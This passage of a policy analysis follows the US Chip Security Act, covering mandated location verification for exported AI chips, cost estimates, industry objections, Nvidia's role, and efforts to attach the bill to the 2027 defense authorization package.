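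Ten people is a small staff for the task. CBO doesn't list inspections abroad or running a ping network among the duties, and its annual cost estimate is slightly below the lowest estimate for the servers alone. The figure makes sense if companies or a third party run the checks and BIS only regulates them. BIS would need more resources if it also had to investigate thousands of chips that don't respond.

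CBO also found that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the level above which federal law treats such a mandate as expensive. That figure excludes the cost of chip tracking. CBO does not count new license conditions, including the security mechanisms, as mandates because exporters have no presumption that BIS will grant them a license. The mandate it did count would require companies without a license to give Commerce information on request, which CBO expects them to have at hand. CBO did not estimate what running the checks would cost Nvidia, a server builder or a data center.

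### Whether it would work, and at what price

On 3 March 2026, before the vote, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said the group could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also called the features costly and warned that a rushed law could damage trust in American chips around the world.

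Neuffer's phrase "potentially infeasible" is hard to apply to the text the committee passed. Under that text, Commerce may require only what is feasible on the day of enactment, and an audit needs nothing on the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that audits also work for "air-gapped" data centers, which have no outside connection and so cannot answer pings. The phrase fits the May text better, which was still the official version on 3 March, although drafts with an audit option had existed since the previous summer.

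The complaint that the technology is untested is fairer. Trade associations had argued earlier that it should be "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress acted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the same associations oppose the deployment that would test it, and points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. Those prototypes show that the method works when the chip's owner cooperates, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work across thousands of sites with unreliable connections, some of them run by people trying to cheat.

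The best independent assessment is the September 2026 report in which CSET recommended pings backed by inspections. CSET judged the possible methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and concluded that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It expected the checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thought their shortcomings limited their net value. In a companion analysis, CSET found pings the more cost-effective of the two methods.

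The cost is not prohibitive, although the SIA's statement might suggest it is. The checks will not stop smuggling by themselves, and the bill's sponsors acknowledged in a March 2026 letter published by Sen. Tom Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof".

To get around the catch-22, CSET also proposes that regulators first let each responsible company choose its own method, watch how the methods perform, and only then decide whether to mandate one. The committee version's list of options allows such a trial period. The danger is that Commerce never decides whether to mandate a method, and companies settle on whichever option is cheapest for them.

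Nvidia designs most of the chips, so it could settle much of the technical argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in talks, the company responded "yeah, of course we can do this", but that its representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

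This is Foster's own account of private conversations, and he is a lead sponsor of the bill, but it is plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as already calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia now sells software that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. Foster's account undercuts the word "infeasible" more than "untested" or "costly". A location check may also be feasible to build but still possible for a determined owner to defeat. Newsroom America reported that Foster did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted such tools voluntarily.

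In June 2026, six tracking firms wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, they argued that stronger verification would reassure chipmakers and their customers, and would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. Stronger verification would certainly increase sales for tracking firms. Their letter shows that companies are willing to supply the service, but it is much weaker evidence that chipmakers would sell more chips. Faster approvals depend on BIS, and the committee version's main requirement does not guarantee them.

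GeoComply has a similar interest. Its paper with the American Security Fund makes a comparison to financial sanctions, where the Treasury Department recommends that online financial companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places. The precedent shows that regulators can build rules around location technology. It is weaker evidence that such rules would stop smugglers, because a bank can refuse service to a customer who hides their location, while a chip keeps working after its owner cuts it off from the servers.

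To account for commercial interests, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS, rather than the companies that sell or own the chips, operate the servers that send the pings. Tracking firms would be natural candidates, and BIS would then have to check their work as well.

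## The attempts to pass the bill through the annual defense bill

Most bills that clear a committee never become law, because the House and Senate have little time to debate them. Sponsors often try to attach such bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress is almost certain to vote on. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

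Presidents also find the defense bill hard to reject. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that President Trump will have to sign almost anything attached to the bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within ten days.

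Getting a measure into the annual defense bill is difficult. The House and Senate each write a version, and their leaders then negotiate a single text that both chambers must pass. Negotiators can add or drop a provision until then. They usually seek the consent of the committees that handle the subject. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls, and it received Cotton's bill in May 2025.

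### The unfinished amendment of August 2025

Huizenga made the first attempt on 29 August 2025, with an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill. The amendment would have given Commerce one year from enactment to require a mechanism "that permits location verification" on every covered chip before export.

The amendment was not ready to become law. The copy on the U.S. House of Representatives website is labeled "Discussion Draft" and contains bracketed questions from the drafters. One, about the register of chips, reads "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The deadlines also conflicted, since Commerce would have had two years to study further mechanisms but only one to report the results.

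During that year's floor debate, House members could offer only amendments on a printed list, under the rule described in the House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-255*. The defense bill that Trump signed in December 2025 did not include Huizenga's proposal or any other requirement to track chips.

A related measure, the GAIN AI Act, came closer to passing. It would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and the Senate included it in its version of the same defense bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the final text, according to Faisal.

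### An assessment first, then a mandate

Huizenga tried again on 28 June 2026, three months after the committee vote. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is more finished and more cautious than the 2025 draft. Commerce would first assess possible chip security mechanisms and their costs. It would then have to recommend a set that could detect smuggling effectively and was technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American leadership in technology.

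If the amendment had become law on 20 December 2026, for example, Commerce would have had to meet these deadlines:

- by 18 July 2027, a report to Congress naming the mechanisms it planned to propose;
- by 16 September 2027, a proposed rule, open to public comment;
- by 20 December 2027, a final rule and the mandate itself.

A mandate would still follow the assessment, no later than in the committee version, but Commerce would have to impose it only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in its own report. The committee version's limit is "to the maximum extent practicable", so if Commerce moved slowly, a critic could point to a working system as proof that more was practicable. It would be much harder to show that Commerce had departed from its own recommendations.

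The amendment requires Commerce to recommend mechanisms that work, so it would be hard for the department to recommend none. But a reluctant secretary could recommend little beyond yearly audits, which would limit the mandate to those measures. If the secretary concluded that no mechanism was both effective and cheap enough, there might be no mandate at all.

The two amendments differ in several other ways.

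| Provision | August 2025 amendment | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Duty to report possible diversion | Commerce must impose it | Commerce may impose it |
| Improvements found by later studies | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Who must supply data for the register, if Commerce asks | Holders of export authorizations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips |
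| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

Making the reporting duty optional is a large concession. Without that duty, a company whose chips stopped answering pings might have no obligation under the new rules to tell BIS. The wider duty to supply data partly makes up for this. Commerce could demand records from a chip designer or a data center's security contractor as well as from the exporter, though it would have to know whom to ask.

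The amendment also lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Commerce could require frequent pings from a new reseller in Malaysia but accept a yearly statement from an established cloud company in Germany. This seems sensible, since a uniform rule would either burden low-risk owners or be too lax for high-risk ones.

The 2026 text would also let Commerce accept certifications from any entity it considers reliable, as well as from American-headquartered companies. The clause on kill switches puts looser limits on what Commerce may impose, because it refers to mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, where the earlier wording was "undermine".

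The House never voted on the amendment. The Rules Committee again allowed only amendments on its list. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the more than 300 amendments up for debate, lists only one from Huizenga, on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. Foster and Moolenaar also had amendments on the list, but none of theirs concerned AI chips.

The House passed its defense bill in July without the chip amendment, in a largely party-line vote of 216-212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version was stalled at the time (Breaking Defense, 2026, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*). Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 of 100 votes, so the final bill would need Democratic support. That may have helped the chip measures, which have sponsors in both parties.

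### The Senate package

By mid-July, the Senate had become the better route for the bill. Senators were set to add three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to their version of the defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The second, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would let Congress block licenses for other advanced chips. The third, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines for China.

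Of the three bills, only the Chip Security Act deals with chips lawfully sold to other countries. A ban on sales to China makes the smuggling of those chips a more pressing problem, because Chinese buyers who cannot get a chip legally will pay more for a smuggled one.

The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the whole package. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, rejected "inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation" and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. The warning fits the MATCH Act better than the Chip Security Act, which would not prohibit any sale that is now legal. The statement Chow quotes does not mention tracking, which China's internet regulator specifically complained about in 2025.

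### Nvidia in November

In November 2026, Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of ties to Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for the Chinese government. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang returned to the job 11 days later, according to Marketplace. President Trump had vouched for him, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

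The affair is relevant to the Chip Security Act because Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company reportedly missing tens of thousands of chips. The US government suspects it of helping China obtain restricted chips. Federal investigators are now examining whether chips were unlawfully rerouted, and the Commerce Department has placed restrictions on seven Asian firms, according to Nash.

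A working location check should reveal a gap of that size, but it would not catch a Chinese company that rents chips in a foreign data center, because those chips are where they should be. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more of this capacity because they feared the scandal would lead Washington to restrict it. Lawmakers were promoting a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to address such rentals. The package under negotiation in December also included language on remote access, as part of the AI Overwatch Act.

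On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress". He was speaking about export controls in general and did not endorse the Chip Security Act by name. Still, the Speaker has great influence over what goes into the final defense bill, and the House had left chip tracking out of its version four months earlier.

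The scandal also damaged lawmakers' confidence in the Commerce Department. Reuters reported that a growing number criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the department's oversight of Nvidia's exports. That confidence matters because every version of the bill lets Commerce decide how strict the checks should be. Lawmakers who distrust the department have good reason to prefer the committee version's wording to an amendment that ties the mandate to Commerce's recommendations.

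### Fleet Intelligence and Huang's testimony

On 30 November, while Congress was deciding whether to require chip tracking by law, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. In 2025 Nvidia had defended such software as optional.

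The announcement makes it much harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, and it covers an important kind of company, as the Megaspeed case shows. But it is a weak substitute for the bill because it applies to only one group of Nvidia's customers and doesn't cover other chipmakers' products. It might not cover a shell company posing as an ordinary corporate buyer. Nvidia could also drop the policy once political attention moved on, while a law would remain unless Congress repealed it.

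Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and acknowledged the sponsors' basic premise, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025, the month members introduced the Chip Security Act, he had told reporters that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted.

It is less clear that Nvidia accepts mandatory tracking. In prepared testimony quoted in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Huang conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, said at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, and asked why Huang now said he supported it. That exchange concerned limits on sales, so it does not show that Nvidia supports mandatory tracking.

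Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures the same day. He had not signaled support for them before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. His endorsement was probably the most important step for the Chip Security Act since the committee vote in March, because he could have kept it out of the defense bill.

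### The case for a clean defense bill

Some opponents wanted a "clean" defense bill, one without the chip measures. In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that such a bill would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

The argument about harm is stronger against a sales ban than against tracking, because a ban takes away customers while a location check still lets every lawful buyer buy. Tracking could make some foreign buyers trust Nvidia less, but that effect is harder to predict. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest reported quarter.

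A separate, procedural objection is that members vote on the final defense bill as a whole, often within days of seeing it, so those who support the military provisions but oppose chip tracking cannot vote against the tracking alone. Drafting errors, such as the conflicting deadlines in the 2025 amendment, can also pass unnoticed.

The Chip Security Act has had more scrutiny than many measures attached to the annual defense bill. Its drafts have been public for well over a year, and a House committee approved it unanimously. But leaders settle the final text in private, and they had not released it when Scott endorsed the package.

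### The White House and the state of the bill

President Trump's position on a tracking mandate has to be inferred from his administration's actions, which do not establish either support or opposition. In 2025 the White House recommended that agencies explore location verification, but it backed Nvidia's effort to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. It then allowed some sales of H200 chips to China.

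The package would conflict with current policy less than the politics might suggest. The administration already bans shipments of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Banks's office has said that the AI Overwatch Act would write that ban into law for 18 months. The president could not lift it during that time. The tracking mandate would leave the administration much more discretion, since Commerce would write the rule and might be able to waive it.

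Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers gained more control over chip exports. He told Marketplace that there was as much as a 65 percent chance that "at least a couple" of the chip measures would pass. This is an advocate's guess, and a couple of the measures could pass without the Chip Security Act being among them.

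On 4 December, Faisal wrote that leaders could release the defense package within days. The tracking clause would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" of advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The word "or" suggests that audits would still be an alternative to pings, as they are in the committee version and the June amendment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said any exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which matches the narrower aim of the 2026 texts.

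The details could still change. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act to let companies service restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of banning the work outright.

Congress had not passed the defense package by 7 December. At a defense forum in California on 5 December, Banks had urged the Senate to act and said that Cotton's export-control legislation was "baked into that bill". The Chip Security Act will lapse unless it becomes law, through the defense package or on its own, before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.
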